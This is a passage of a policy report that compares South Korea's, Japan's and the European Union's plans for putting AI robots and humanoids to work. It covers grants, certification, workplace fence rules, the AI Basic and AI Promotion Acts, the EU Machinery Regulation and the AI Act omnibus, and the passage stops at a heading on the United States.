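The small-business ministry's trials are far more numerous. The table gives the plan as officials presented it on 24 November 2026.

| Type of trial | Consortia planned | State money for each |
|---|---|---|
| Work now done by hand | 79 | Up to 1 billion won over two years |
| Hazardous work such as casting and welding | 39 | Up to 2 billion won over two years |
| Test of an AI supplier's product in a real factory | 615 over three years | 200 to 400 million won |
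| Whole factory | 10, chosen from 30 funded designs | Up to 4.5 billion won over three years |

These figures were still changing. In October, officials offered up to 2.5 billion won for hazardous work and put the three-year program's total at 340 billion. By November the total was 440 billion. The grants in the table add up to between 325 and 448 billion, depending on how much each supplier test receives, so either total is possible.

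A foundry that wants a robot to handle hot castings, for example, forms a consortium with a technology company. The foundry supplies the site and the problem, and the technology company builds the model and the robot. In October officials capped the state's share at 70% for both manual and hazardous work, so a grant of 1 billion won requires at least 430 million won from the consortium. That is a lot for a small firm, and it gives the owner a good reason to check that the robot works. The supplier tests lack this financial incentive because the state plans to pay their whole cost. The ministry reasonably argues that AI companies struggle to find the money and sites to prove their products, but full funding also lets a company try out a weak product in someone else's factory at little cost to itself.

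The science and small-business ministries agreed in September to link technology that succeeds in their trials to state grants for "smart factories" (성, 2026, *정부, 중소 스마트공장에 '피지컬 AI' 심는다…특화 지원 프로그램 신설*). 이데일리's *중기부, 스마트제조혁신에 5조 투입해 피지컬AI 확산시킨다* (2026) reports that the small-business ministry plans to put more than 5 trillion won of state resources into smart manufacturing by 2030. Hundreds of factories could therefore copy any design that passes the trials, even one with poor safety.

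The foundry's owner carries the heaviest legal risk, even though the other partners know more about the model. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022 and extended to firms with five or more workers in 2024, an owner whose neglect of safety duties leads to a worker's death faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. The technology company can owe damages under product liability law if its robot was defective, but someone must first identify the defect, which is hard when the fault lies in the model's several billion learned numbers. A careful owner will demand test results before switching the robot on, but one who cannot find workers may trust the supplier instead.

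### Fences, and the first 20 humanoids

Article 223 of the South Korean labour ministry's workplace safety standards requires employers to put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a working robot. Where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence, the employer must install a pressure mat, a light beam or another sensor that detects people. The ministry can waive these measures for robots that meet Korean or internationally accepted safety standards, which has allowed small collaborative arms to work beside people without a fence.

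This scheme suits humanoids badly, because a robot that walks between workstations cannot do its job inside a fence. The waiver depends on having a suitable standard, and the Korean bodies that would assess humanoids began drafting a guideline for them only in October 2026. The first periodic inspection of an industrial robot is due within three years of installation, so a two-year trial can finish before an inspection is required.

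Korea's other way around the fence requirement is its regulatory sandbox. Since 2019 the industry and science ministries have each been able to exempt a firm from a rule for a trial of up to two years, extendable once. Firms must carry liability insurance and meet the ministry's conditions. The science ministry also plans a Physical AI Promotion Act, which would provide for trial zones, regulatory exemptions and measures on safety and reliability, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, K-피지컬 AI 풀스택 전략 공개…"독자 기술력 확산 목표*. Lawmakers have yet to settle the text, so it is unclear whether the exemptions or the safety measures will have more force.

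Starting with 20 humanoids limits the harm if something goes wrong, but a first year without accidents would be weak evidence for buying 1,700. If each of the 20 robots works 2,000 hours in a year, they will work 40,000 hours in all. By a standard statistical rule, even if nobody gets hurt in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one accident in about 13,000 hours. At that rate, 1,700 robots working the same hours each would cause about 250 accidents a year, though the true rate may be far lower.

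### Certificates from a promotion agency

Outside the factory fence, the checks belong mostly to the ministries that promote robots.

| Rule | Ministry in charge | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety standards | Labour | Fences, sensors or a recognised standard | Binding on employers |
| Certificate for outdoor mobile robots | Industry | Robots that use pavements, up to 500 kg and 15 km/h | Binding since November 2023 |
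| KC mark | Industry and science | Electrical safety, radio and interference | Binding before sale for listed products |
| AI Basic Act | Science | "High-impact" AI in listed fields | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Humanoid guideline | Industry, through its robot institute | Safety and performance | Draft |

South Korea's most developed scheme covers delivery robots. Its law promoting intelligent robots, as amended in 2023, lets certified robots use the pavement, where traffic law treats them as pedestrians. A robot must pass 16 tests, including tests of its speed and how it uses a crossing, and its operator must carry insurance. Before the amendment, such robots needed an exemption to use pavements lawfully, so the promotional law added a check that makers accepted in return for access.

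The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), a public institute under the industry ministry, certifies these robots, but its main job is to help the industry grow. KIRIA is also leading work on the humanoid guideline. It is reviewing a draft with the ministries concerned and will settle the details after testing real robots and hearing from industry, 전자신문 reported. The state's first large purchases are due in 2027, so the guideline may not be ready before the robots it is meant to cover are bought. Even when finished, it would be binding only through the purchase contracts.

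In November LG Electronics signed an agreement to help build the evaluation system at KIRIA's humanoid safety certification centre. LG also plans to put its own robot, CLOiD, through a pilot certification there, according to 황 (2026), in *LG전자, 한국로봇산업진흥원과 휴머노이드 로봇 품질 경쟁력 강화*. LG's argument for testing early in development is reasonable, since safety is cheaper to design in than to add later. But LG is helping to design tests that it will be the first company to take. CLOiD has a wheeled base, and LG doesn't expect to unveil a two-legged robot until early 2027. Tests built around a wheeled machine could easily miss falling, the hazard that most distinguishes humanoids.

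The AI Basic Act adds little regulation of factory robots. The version that took effect in January imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on companies whose AI could seriously affect people's safety or rights in listed fields, including health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. It may well cover a surgical robot, but it doesn't appear to cover a welding robot in a parts factory, however capable its model. The science ministry has suspended fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about 23,000 dollars).

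### A mark that also slows down rivals

KC certification is the first check foreign makers face. UBTech told Chen that it had to adapt its communications modules and radio settings for Korea. Anyverse Dynamics, a Beijing start-up that plans trials in Korean cafes, is also working on certification. Many countries have similar radio requirements, which protect other users of the spectrum. But they raise the cost of entering the market, and a company that sells only a few dozen robots in Korea has to spread that cost over few sales.

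Chinese makers are selling robots in Korea despite the barrier. China exported 96 million yuan of humanoids, robot dogs and similar machines to Korea in the first seven months of 2026, about a tenth of its exports of these machines and more than to any country except the United States and Japan. Eight of the ten best-selling Chinese humanoid makers have begun certification, filed trademarks or set up sales channels in Korea, according to a market report that Chen cites. Ethan Qi, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Chen that Korea has no locally built humanoids available at scale, which has given Chinese suppliers an opening.

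At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon brought in robots made by Unitree and AgiBot to press the government on Korea's competitiveness. Lee worried that Korea is falling behind. Officials could respond by loosening domestic rules so that Korean makers catch up, or by writing a demanding humanoid certificate that LG, which helped to build the test, is ready for before UBTech is. The certificate would make safety checks stricter for reasons that have little to do with safety, but workers would still benefit if the tests measured the right hazards. A radio test doesn't measure them, so a robot whose wireless module has a KC mark could still crush a worker's foot.

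### Pressure to loosen and pressure to tighten

Industry wants looser rules, including on privacy. In *AI·로봇 혁신 막는 낡은 규제… 글로벌 경쟁 뒤처진다* (이, 2026), a robot engineer says that developers of self-driving cars may train on raw recordings, while robot developers must use recordings with blurred faces and altered voices. The engineer says care robots need to learn from people's eyebrows, the corners of their mouths and their gaze direction. Access to this data could make the robots safer, because a robot that cannot tell that someone is in pain may go on lifting them. But care robots record people in their bedrooms and bathrooms, so an exemption like the one for self-driving cars would need much tighter limits on who can see the recordings.

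Some robot makers are arranging safety checks without waiting for the state. In November, the humanoid maker Robros and the robot safety company Safetics agreed to set up a way to verify humanoids where they work, starting with universities and research institutes, according to 이데일리's *휴머노이드 안전하게 쓰려면…로브로스·세이프틱스 협력* (2026). On-site checks suit robots that run on learned models, but Safetics is a business partner of the company whose robots it will check.

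In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union declared that no Atlas, the humanoid robot built by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would enter a plant without the union's agreement. The union was mainly defending jobs, but a veto also gives the workers who would stand next to the robots leverage to ask about stopping distances and falls before one arrives. Most of the small manufacturers that the state is funding have no union with that kind of power.

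A case in Ansan shows how much the labour ministry's robot safety checks depend on site visits. In April 2026 inspectors ordered corrections at a manufacturer there that employs many foreign workers, and the company later reported that it had made them. When the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, arrived unannounced on 9 September, a robot was running with its guard door open. The ministry said it would recheck 500 high-risk sites, according to 헤럴드경제's *“다 고쳤다”더니 방호문 열린 채 로봇 가동* (2026). An open guard door is about the easiest violation for an inspector to find. With an unfenced humanoid, the equivalent failure might be a speed limit raised to meet a quota or an untested model update, which an inspector would not notice by walking through the factory.

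## What does Japan promote, and how does it check robots?

Japan's robot target is far larger than China's or South Korea's, but its deadline is much later. The government plans to have about 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, roughly one for every eleven people. On 8 December 2026 it presented a draft action plan for 350,000 AI robots by 2030, which the cabinet is due to adopt by the end of the year, according to *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Japan has binding rules for workplace robots but handles AI mostly through voluntary guidelines.

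### Ten million robots in 18 sectors

The 2040 target of 10 million robots comes from *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026), the AI robotics strategy that a conference of ministries published in March and revised on 27 May. The summary of the March version gave no number of robots, and the May revision set the figure. On 30 April, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) still listed 16 sectors in *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026). The May revision increased these to 18 by adding medicine as one sector and restaurants and food manufacturing as another.

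The target covers robots that operate autonomously and can do several kinds of work, whether they move on two legs, four legs or wheels, but it excludes self-driving cars and drones. A wheeled robot that carries trays in a care home counts as much as a humanoid, so Japan could reach the target with few humanoids.

The government's main argument for robots is that Japan is running out of workers. It expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, for example, and wants robots to take over heavy and dangerous jobs. It also has a commercial motive. Japanese firms held about 66% of the world market for industrial robots in 2022 but only 12% of the market for service robots, according to METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第1回事務局資料* (2026). The strategy aims for a Japanese share of more than 30% of the world market for multi-purpose robots, which the government expects to reach 60 trillion yen by 2040.

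The ministries also published roadmaps for most of the sectors in *各分野別のAIロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026). The roadmaps set targets for the number of robots in some sectors and list the legal questions officials still have to settle.

| Sector | Robots by 2030 | Robots by 2040 | One open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories making small batches | 160,000 | 2.21 million | Fire rules for robots that charge unattended |
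| Warehouses and delivery | 80,000 | 1.6 million | How robots pass through fire barriers |
| Shops | 70,000 | 1.53 million | Which safety rules apply to AI robots |
| Construction | 30,000 | 620,000 | Traffic rules for four-legged robots on public roads |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 | Overlap between traffic law and a technical standard |
| Care | None set | 700,000 | Who is responsible if a robot hits a resident |

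The five figures for 2030 add up to 347,000, so the 350,000 in the December draft probably comes from these roadmaps. To reach 10 million ten years later, Japan would have to increase the number of robots by about 40% a year, adding almost a million a year on average. The ministries calculated the targets assuming they will have all the policy resources they need, so the 10 million is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

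### The trillion yen pays for a model

Japan's target of 10 million AI robots is separate from its plan to fund a home-grown foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. News reports in July covered the two together, including CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The state will spend up to 1 trillion yen (about 6.2 billion dollars) on the model over five years. The first 387.3 billion yen is for fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on progress, according to Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*. The strategy gives no total cost for the 10 million robots, but it promises trial subsidies, measures to reduce the risk for large buyers, and public purchases for disaster response, construction and defence.

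METI and NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial technology, commissioned a consortium called Noetra to build the model. According to 李's *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*, Noetra's main shareholders are SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, and it expects to have 44 investors. The model is meant to handle language, images, video and sensor data, so that robots can interpret their surroundings and act without a fixed program.

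Each year the government will check whether Noetra has met its milestones and then decide whether to keep paying, so the 1 trillion yen is a ceiling. 李 does not list the milestones, and neither 李 nor Chen mentions safety as a condition. If the reviews measure only capability, Noetra will have a strong financial reason to work on capability first. The government could easily add a safety measure, such as how often a test robot running the model stops for a person in an unfamiliar room. It will still have more than 600 billion yen to release after the first year, which gives it the leverage to insist on one.

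A safety review at this stage could affect many robots at once. Under the strategy, the home-grown model would help train models that control robots, partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A separate body, the AI Robot Association, is already developing a robot model with NEDO funding and plans to release a test version as open source around June 2027. A tendency to misjudge where people are could pass from one model into machines in several sectors. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because the same model might be harmless in a small tray carrier and dangerous in a heavy humanoid. The strategy therefore calls for checks on the whole system as well as the model.

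### A certificate without a date

METI's April presentation put rules, standards and safety certification under the same heading as stimulating demand. The grouping makes commercial sense because a hospital is more likely to buy a robot that an outside body has checked, and it also means the officials who design the certificate have a sales target to meet.

The government's documents differ on how firm the plan for certification is. The one-page *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a summary of the main policies, commits the state to setting up a certification scheme and linking government support to it. The official summary of the revised strategy commits the state only to considering one. The full strategy suggests making certification a condition of support for buyers, but does not say who would test the robots or when the scheme would start.

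A condition like that could matter more than a new law in the early years, when many buyers will want subsidies. But it would not apply to companies that pay for their own robots, and those companies would have to buy many of the 10 million.

Responsibility is less settled. The strategy lists the division of responsibility in operation as an obstacle to using AI robots, and the roadmaps give examples. In shipbuilding, a robot could injure someone or damage a hull, and officials want it to record its AI's decisions and its sensor readings. They also want clearer boundaries of responsibility between the maker, the integrator (the firm that fits the robot into the workplace) and the user. In hotels, guests don't know whom to approach if a robot breaks their luggage.

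Under the security roadmap, a patrol robot on a public path may fall under both traffic law and a Japanese industrial standard with a similar purpose. The roadmap describes complying with both as a heavy burden, as well as having to be certified to the standard again after each version upgrade. The ministries promise to avoid excessive double regulation. Removing a duplicate test would do little harm, but tests are worth repeating after an upgrade because a new model can change how the robot behaves around people. A sensible compromise would be a short set of repeat tests for any update that affects how the robot moves or detects people.

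### Care robots were certified early and sold slowly

Japan has promoted a new kind of robot before, and it developed safety tests for it early. From 2009 to 2013, NEDO ran a project on robots that help people in daily life. At the time, makers had no agreed way to show that a machine that lifts a frail person or straps onto their legs was safe. The project's researchers developed test methods, and in 2010 a robot safety centre opened in Tsukuba, where engineers could test collisions, stability and electrical interference. Japanese experts brought this work to the international committee that wrote ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, published in February 2014.

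In 2013 the Japan Quality Assurance Organization, a private certifier, certified Cyberdyne's HAL, a motorised suit that helps people move their legs, against a draft of the standard. In 2014 it certified Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed, one side of which detaches to become a wheelchair so that carers don't have to lift the person.

Japan's approach is a good example of industrial policy improving safety. The state paid for test methods that no single maker had much reason to develop, since competitors would have used them too. Makers accepted the tests because they expected a certificate to help them sell robots.

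However, sales disappointed. A 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions found that only about 10% had introduced any care robot, according to a 2023 MIT Technology Review article by James Wright, an anthropologist who studied robots in a Japanese care home. A 2021 study of 444 people who gave care at home found that 2% had experience with one. These figures include robots without an ISO 13482 certificate, so certified robots must have reached even fewer places. Wright found that the robots he studied created work for staff, who had to move, clean and watch over them. Staff soon stopped using a lifting robot, he found, because it took too long to wheel from room to room.

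Price was also a problem. The state fixes the fees that care homes receive, so a home cannot charge residents more to pay for a robot, and the care roadmap still lists this as an obstacle. The problems extended beyond care. NEDO's *ロボットアクションプラン* (2023) counted more than 30 public-private projects since the national robot strategy of 2015 and still found a gap between the technology and what workplaces needed.

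In its 2026 strategy, the Japanese government rejects the earlier approach of developing and testing the technology first and encouraging people to adopt it afterwards. Makers would not invest in mass production without buyers, and prices stayed too high to attract them. The government now wants to expand supply and demand together, and to use data from working robots to improve the next ones.

That is a reasonable explanation for why care robots sold badly, but the new approach carries a risk. Trials delayed sales, but they also gave testers time to find faults while few people were exposed. Now more of the learning happens after the robot has started work. The care roadmap still describes the classification of safety standards for AI robots as inadequate, even though Japan helped write ISO 13482, the international standard for care robots. That standard predates vision-language-action models,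 and its drafters had machines like HAL in mind.

### When may a robot work without a fence?

Japan's most important binding rule for AI robots, found in its workplace safety regulations, requires employers to put up a fence or enclosure, or take equivalent measures, if an industrial robot could endanger workers while it runs. The rule exempts robots whose strongest motor has a rated output of 80 watts or less. A small tabletop arm may be exempt, but a walking humanoid normally needs stronger motors in its legs.

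In 2013 the health and labour ministry clarified that employers can do without a fence if they carry out a risk assessment and conclude that contact with the robot no longer poses a danger. They can also do without one if the maker and installer show that the robot meets the international standards for industrial robots. This opened the way for collaborative arms, which work slowly and gently enough to share a bench with people.

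A risk assessment works well for an arm that repeats a program, but much less well for a robot that runs on a learned model, because nobody can list its movements in advance. An employer could still set hard limits on speed and force, enforced outside the model, and assess the worst the robot could do within them. For a humanoid, the assessment would have to include falling on someone, which a speed limit does not prevent.

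The roadmaps for at least twelve sectors list the fence rule as an issue. An expert panel has been working out what to examine for machines that operate autonomously or by remote control, including the employer's duties, the skills workers need and the technical level of the machine for each kind of task. The government plans to use the results to decide what to require of each type of machine, including AI robots. This could lead to a better rule than the present one, which depends only on whether there is a danger and leaves the employer to judge that.

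The health and labour ministry, which has little stake in robot sales, enforces the fence rule in factories through its labour inspectorate. Its position is more awkward in care homes, because it also oversees care services and supports the introduction of care technology. The fence rule protects workers, but care home residents, hotel guests and shoppers depend on other laws, such as product liability, which mostly apply after someone has been hurt.

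IVA's *The East Asian Robotics Boom* (2025), a paper from the Swedish academy of engineering, argues that East Asian governments promote robots without systematically consulting unions or the relevant ministries. The claim about ministries fits Japan poorly, since the ministries responsible for each sector helped write the roadmaps. The claim about unions fits better, since the strategy names technical experts, large customers and integrators as participants in a planned national test hub, but no unions, even though workers would be the first to work beside the robots.

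### Guidelines for AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It directs the government to promote AI and lets it investigate problems and advise companies, but it contains no fines for AI developers. Companies are expected to follow guidelines, which ministries last updated in March 2026.

The most specific guidance on robots is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026). The institute developed it from tests of a robot that serves food in restaurants and a delivery robot that a remote operator supervises. The guide covers psychological and social harm as well as injury, and sets out nine things to evaluate, including whether the robot avoids sudden starts and stops, whether a person can step in, and whether the robot correctly understands what people want. For the restaurant robot, evaluators should consider children who run up to it and customers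 who find its voice intimidating. For the delivery robot, they should consider what happens when the connection drops and whether the operator can tell in time that help is needed.

The institute also warns companies against judging a safety measure by expected financial loss alone, since a wrong estimate could hide a serious danger. This is good advice for companies in a hurry, but following it is voluntary.

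The case for guidelines is strongest when nobody yet knows how to test a technology. A test written into law in 2026 might measure the wrong thing by 2028, and parliament would need time to change it. The institute can revise its guide as it learns, and it plans to. Companies may also speak more openly about near misses to a body that cannot punish them. The fence rule and product liability law still apply to robots under Japan's approach.

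However, the guide does not yet cover the robots that the strategy mainly promotes. It covers language models and image and speech recognition, and leaves vision-language-action models and robot foundation models to later editions. The institute states that following the guide guarantees neither safety nor compliance with the law, so each company still has to make its own assessment. The companies that do so will probably be those that would have been careful without the guide.

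Guidelines are a reasonable starting point for a few thousand serving robots, but they are much harder to defend for hundreds of thousands of stronger machines that share rooms with people who never agreed to work with them. The planned certificate could address this problem if the institute turned its criteria into tests with pass marks, and if buyers had to ask for them.

### Fourteen years or six months

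Japan's main target is 14 years off, whereas China's June 2026 notice gave local governments and state firms about six months to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids. This difference in timing affects what the authorities can find out before most of the robots arrive.

In six months, a host firm can check that a robot does its job, keeps to a speed limit and stops when someone presses the stop button. It cannot wait for a new mandatory standard, which takes about 18 months to write in China, or learn how worn joints and dirty cameras affect the robot after three years. Accident data also comes too late, because even if 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours in a year, the six-month deadline would pass before they had produced the full 20 million hours of experience.

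Japan has time to do all of this. If it reaches 350,000 robots in 2030, a single year at the same working hours would yield 700 million hours of use. That would be enough to reveal even rare kinds of serious injury, provided that employers report them and record which model the robot was running. The roadmaps also concentrate on patrolling and moving things until about 2030, and leave work that needs skilled fingers, such as helping someone to dress, for later. Officials considered how much failure would be acceptable in each task. Regulators could therefore study robots that carry laundry before they have to judge robots that bathe people.

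The short deadline has one advantage for safety. It covers only 10,000 robots, so a serious fault would come to light while few people were exposed. A distant deadline can let officials put off difficult decisions. If the target is for 2040, nobody has to settle this year who is responsible for a care robot's mistakes, and most of the ministers who set the target will have left office by then. The government has not made growth after 2030 depend on the safety record up to that point. The ministries say they will revise the roadmaps as needed, in line with technical progress and adoption.

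Some of Japan's robots are due much sooner than 2040. Under the roadmaps, robots would patrol buildings for security firms or carry parts between factory workstations within one or two years. The certification scheme has no start date, so many of these robots may begin work based on the employer's own risk assessment, much as China's humanoids begin work based on a pass mark set by the host firm.

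## How do the European Union, the United States and others compare?

The European Union's new machine safety law will apply from 20 January 2027, but the EU has no target for the number of robots at work. China, South Korea and Japan have set such targets but are still drafting most of their rules for robots that use machine learning. The United States has neither a robot target nor a safety law written for robots, and relies mainly on general workplace rules, voluntary standards and lawsuits.

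### Which robots need an outside assessor in the EU?

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and binds makers directly in every member state. All machines must meet the safety requirements in its Annex III. Who checks that they do depends on whether Annex I lists the machine.

| Place on the list | Examples | Who assesses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most machines | The maker |
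| Part B | Wood saws, metal presses, devices that detect people | The maker, if it follows recognised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A | Vehicle lifts, safety components that learn | Always a notified body |

The list does not mention humanoids or any other robots. A maker can therefore assess its own humanoid, even if a vision-language-action model chooses every movement, as long as no learned system performs a safety function. If a warehouse humanoid stopped for people using a laser scanner with fixed logic, the scanner's maker would follow the Part B rules, and the robot's maker could itself declare the whole machine safe. If the robot's maker replaced the scanner with a learned model that spots people in camera images, a notified body would probably have to assess that model. It would not have to assess the model that decides how to stack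 boxes, because Part A covers only the learned safety system in such machines.

Drawing the line there makes sense because a reliable conventional stop limits the harm a bad decision can do, and notified bodies have limited time. But a bad decision, such as leaving a box in front of a fire door, can endanger people without triggering the stop.

The Commission can add a category to Part A if the category presents a serious potential risk and meets one of several further conditions. These include a lack of recognised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Humanoids arguably meet both. The Commission must consider accident data, but neither condition requires a record of past injuries, so the Commission could act before many people have been hurt.

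### When does a safety component learn?

Part A covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers most robot models, which learn in the developer's data centre and stay the same on the robot until the next update.

On a narrow reading of "self-evolving", the term excludes a model that no longer learns, so the maker of a person detector built with machine learning might avoid a notified body by freezing the model before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a company that writes about compliance, argues for a wider reading, in which the model evolves during training and the effects appear when the machine runs.

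The wider reading makes more sense for safety, because a detector that overlooks a kneeling worker is just as dangerous whether it is frozen or still learning. The narrow reading fits the wording better, since the drafters could have written "machine learning" alone, and "self-evolving" seems to add a further condition. Makers wanted the Commission to settle the question in its guide to the regulation, but the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that the text was already clear.

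### What the regulation requires of robots that learn

Among other things, Annex III requires that the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. The first rule is a useful limit for a robot arm that packs one product. The maker of a humanoid sold to do whatever its owner asks must define either a narrow task, which gives up the main selling point, or one as broad as "warehouse work", which rules out very little.

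The regulation also requires the control system to be able to keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for one year, and a log of safety software versions for five years. This partly addresses the problem that a robot may behave differently after an update. However, the records cover only safety software, so they need not show which version of the box-stacking model was running. They also exist only so that authorities can check compliance, so an injured worker has no right to them under this rule.

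The regulation also requires a machine to be "stable enough to avoid overturning, falling or uncontrolled movements", and a power failure must not create a hazard. Read strictly, this would keep most walking humanoids off the market, since they may collapse when they lose power. But where current technology cannot meet the regulation's objectives, the maker must come as close as possible. A maker could argue that a robot meets this standard if it crouches before losing power.

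Nobody has yet published a finished international standard for walking robots, so makers and authorities will have to settle disputes about these robots case by case. Where no recognised standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessment on current technical standards and also to consider the latest science to limit their liability.

Updates are a weak point in the rules. A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the duties of its manufacturer, but changes that the original maker foresaw or planned do not count as substantial modifications. A robot maker can plan for regular model updates from the start, so a new version does not automatically count as a new machine, though the maker must still keep the product in line with the requirements.

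### How the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation share the work

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied to AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. Its duties for "high-risk" AI in products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that date and how the two laws divide coverage of AI in machinery.

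| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus takes effect, and machinery leaves the AI Act's direct high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including outside assessment of safety components that learn |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties begin for AI in other products, and new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

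The Commission will write the new machinery requirements as a delegated act, a law it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until recognised machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, concludes that lawmakers meant to keep the duties but reorganise them, and that the result depends on what the delegated act contains.

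The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to every robot with a learned model. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the law also requires a third party to assess the product. For machinery, that requirement mostly depends on the disputed term "self-evolving". If the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, a person detector with a frozen model could be exempt from both third-party assessment and the high-risk duties.

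In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, ETUC leaders call the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. They also say the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. That is only partly right, since the regulation already requires assessment by a notified body and decision records kept for a year for self-evolving safety systems.

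Their argument about training data is stronger. The Machinery Regulation does not specifically require a maker to check whether a person detector learned from enough images of people who are kneeling, using a wheelchair or wearing dark clothes. The AI Act's data rules would have covered this from August 2027 for detectors that count as high-risk, so workers may wait up to a year longer for that protection. The omnibus gave AI in other products the same delay. Moving machinery out of the AI Act also made it less certain what the duties will be.

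### The industry's complaint and the safety bodies' reply

In September 2025 several industry associations published *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They asked to delay the outside assessment of learned safety components until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had defined the term. Otherwise, they argued, notified bodies, authorities and machine makers would interpret the rules differently across the EU. The guide had no firm date, so the delay would have had no fixed end.

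ETUC opposed the request. It pointed out that authorities can approve notified bodies before standards are finished, by reviewing their staff and procedures and having them demonstrate their work on test models. It added that by 2029 buyers would struggle to tell which machines met the higher requirements. The first point is a good reply to the industry's legal argument but a weaker reply to its practical one, because two competent notified bodies could still set different pass marks for the same detector.

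By February 2026 the industry had dropped the AI request. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), it asked only to move the rules on hacking and software logs to December 2027, when a separate EU cybersecurity law takes effect. It estimated that compliance would cost more than 1 million euros for each platform architecture, the basic design behind a family of machines. The itemised costs total 1.33 million euros, of which 1.2 million pays for six full-time staff for two years, so a company that needs three people would pay about half as much. The regulation's consolidated text of 29 May 2026 still had the original date of January 2027.

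The industry had more success in getting machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), from ZVEI, Germany's electrical and digital industry association, argued that makers of industrial robots faced two overlapping assessments for one product. It cited Commission estimates of up to 319,000 euros in extra costs for one high-risk AI product, or 23,850 to 40,400 euros for firms that can build on existing management systems. The highest estimate works out to 319 euros each for 1,000 humanoids, but almost 32,000 euros each for a specialised machine that sells ten copies, so the complaint is strongest for small production runs.

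Germany's machine builders' association, the VDMA, said the AI Act was delaying the adoption of industrial AI, according to plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. ZVEI said it wanted one procedure with the same level of protection. The AI Act already let makers combine the two assessments, but ZVEI said too few notified bodies were approved to do both.

KAN (2026), Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, accepted that unfinished standards could justify postponing the AI Act's technical requirements. But it saw no such reason to delay the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do, and it wanted AI in products to follow the same timetable as other high-risk uses. KAN's view deserves particular weight because its members include employers as well as unions, governments and accident insurers.

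industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, called the political deal reached in May a dangerous turning point for workers who operate machinery. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The industry therefore changed which law will contain the AI requirements, but not when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. From January, a manufacturer whose safety component clearly counts as self-evolving will need a notified body, even if the standards are not ready.

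### What the EU spends on robots

EU robotics funding goes mostly to research and is usually shared with other technologies. The Commission committed up to 1.3 billion euros from its research program to a partnership on AI, data and robotics for 2021 to 2027, or up to about 190 million euros a year for all three fields. In October 2025 it announced a strategy to mobilise about 1 billion euros for the use of AI in public services and ten industries, including robotics. The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* announced funding calls for emerging digital technology, data services and trustworthy AI. Member states also run their own programs.

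The European project GRAIL is building a foundation model for robots, from factory arms to humanoids. It plans to test the model on more than ten types of robot in at least five industries, including car making, steel and electronics. Its stated goals include building in human supervision and intervention. This is a promise from the developers, but it makes a safety feature one of the project's main outputs, whereas Japan's published plans for its home-grown model mention no safety condition.

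The EU may soon promote robots more actively. Digital Journal's *Europe bids to be robot superpower like US, China* (2026) describes a live demonstration in Brussels where robots cleaned, recycled objects and demonstrated parcel delivery. Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave its president, Ursula von der Leyen, his first recommendations on 30 November. Snabe also chairs Siemens, which sells factory automation and would gain from faster adoption. This resembles the overlap between makers and policymakers in China and South Korea, but the EU recommendations arrived after lawmakers had fixed the main safety date.

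### The United States: tax breaks, general duties and lawsuits

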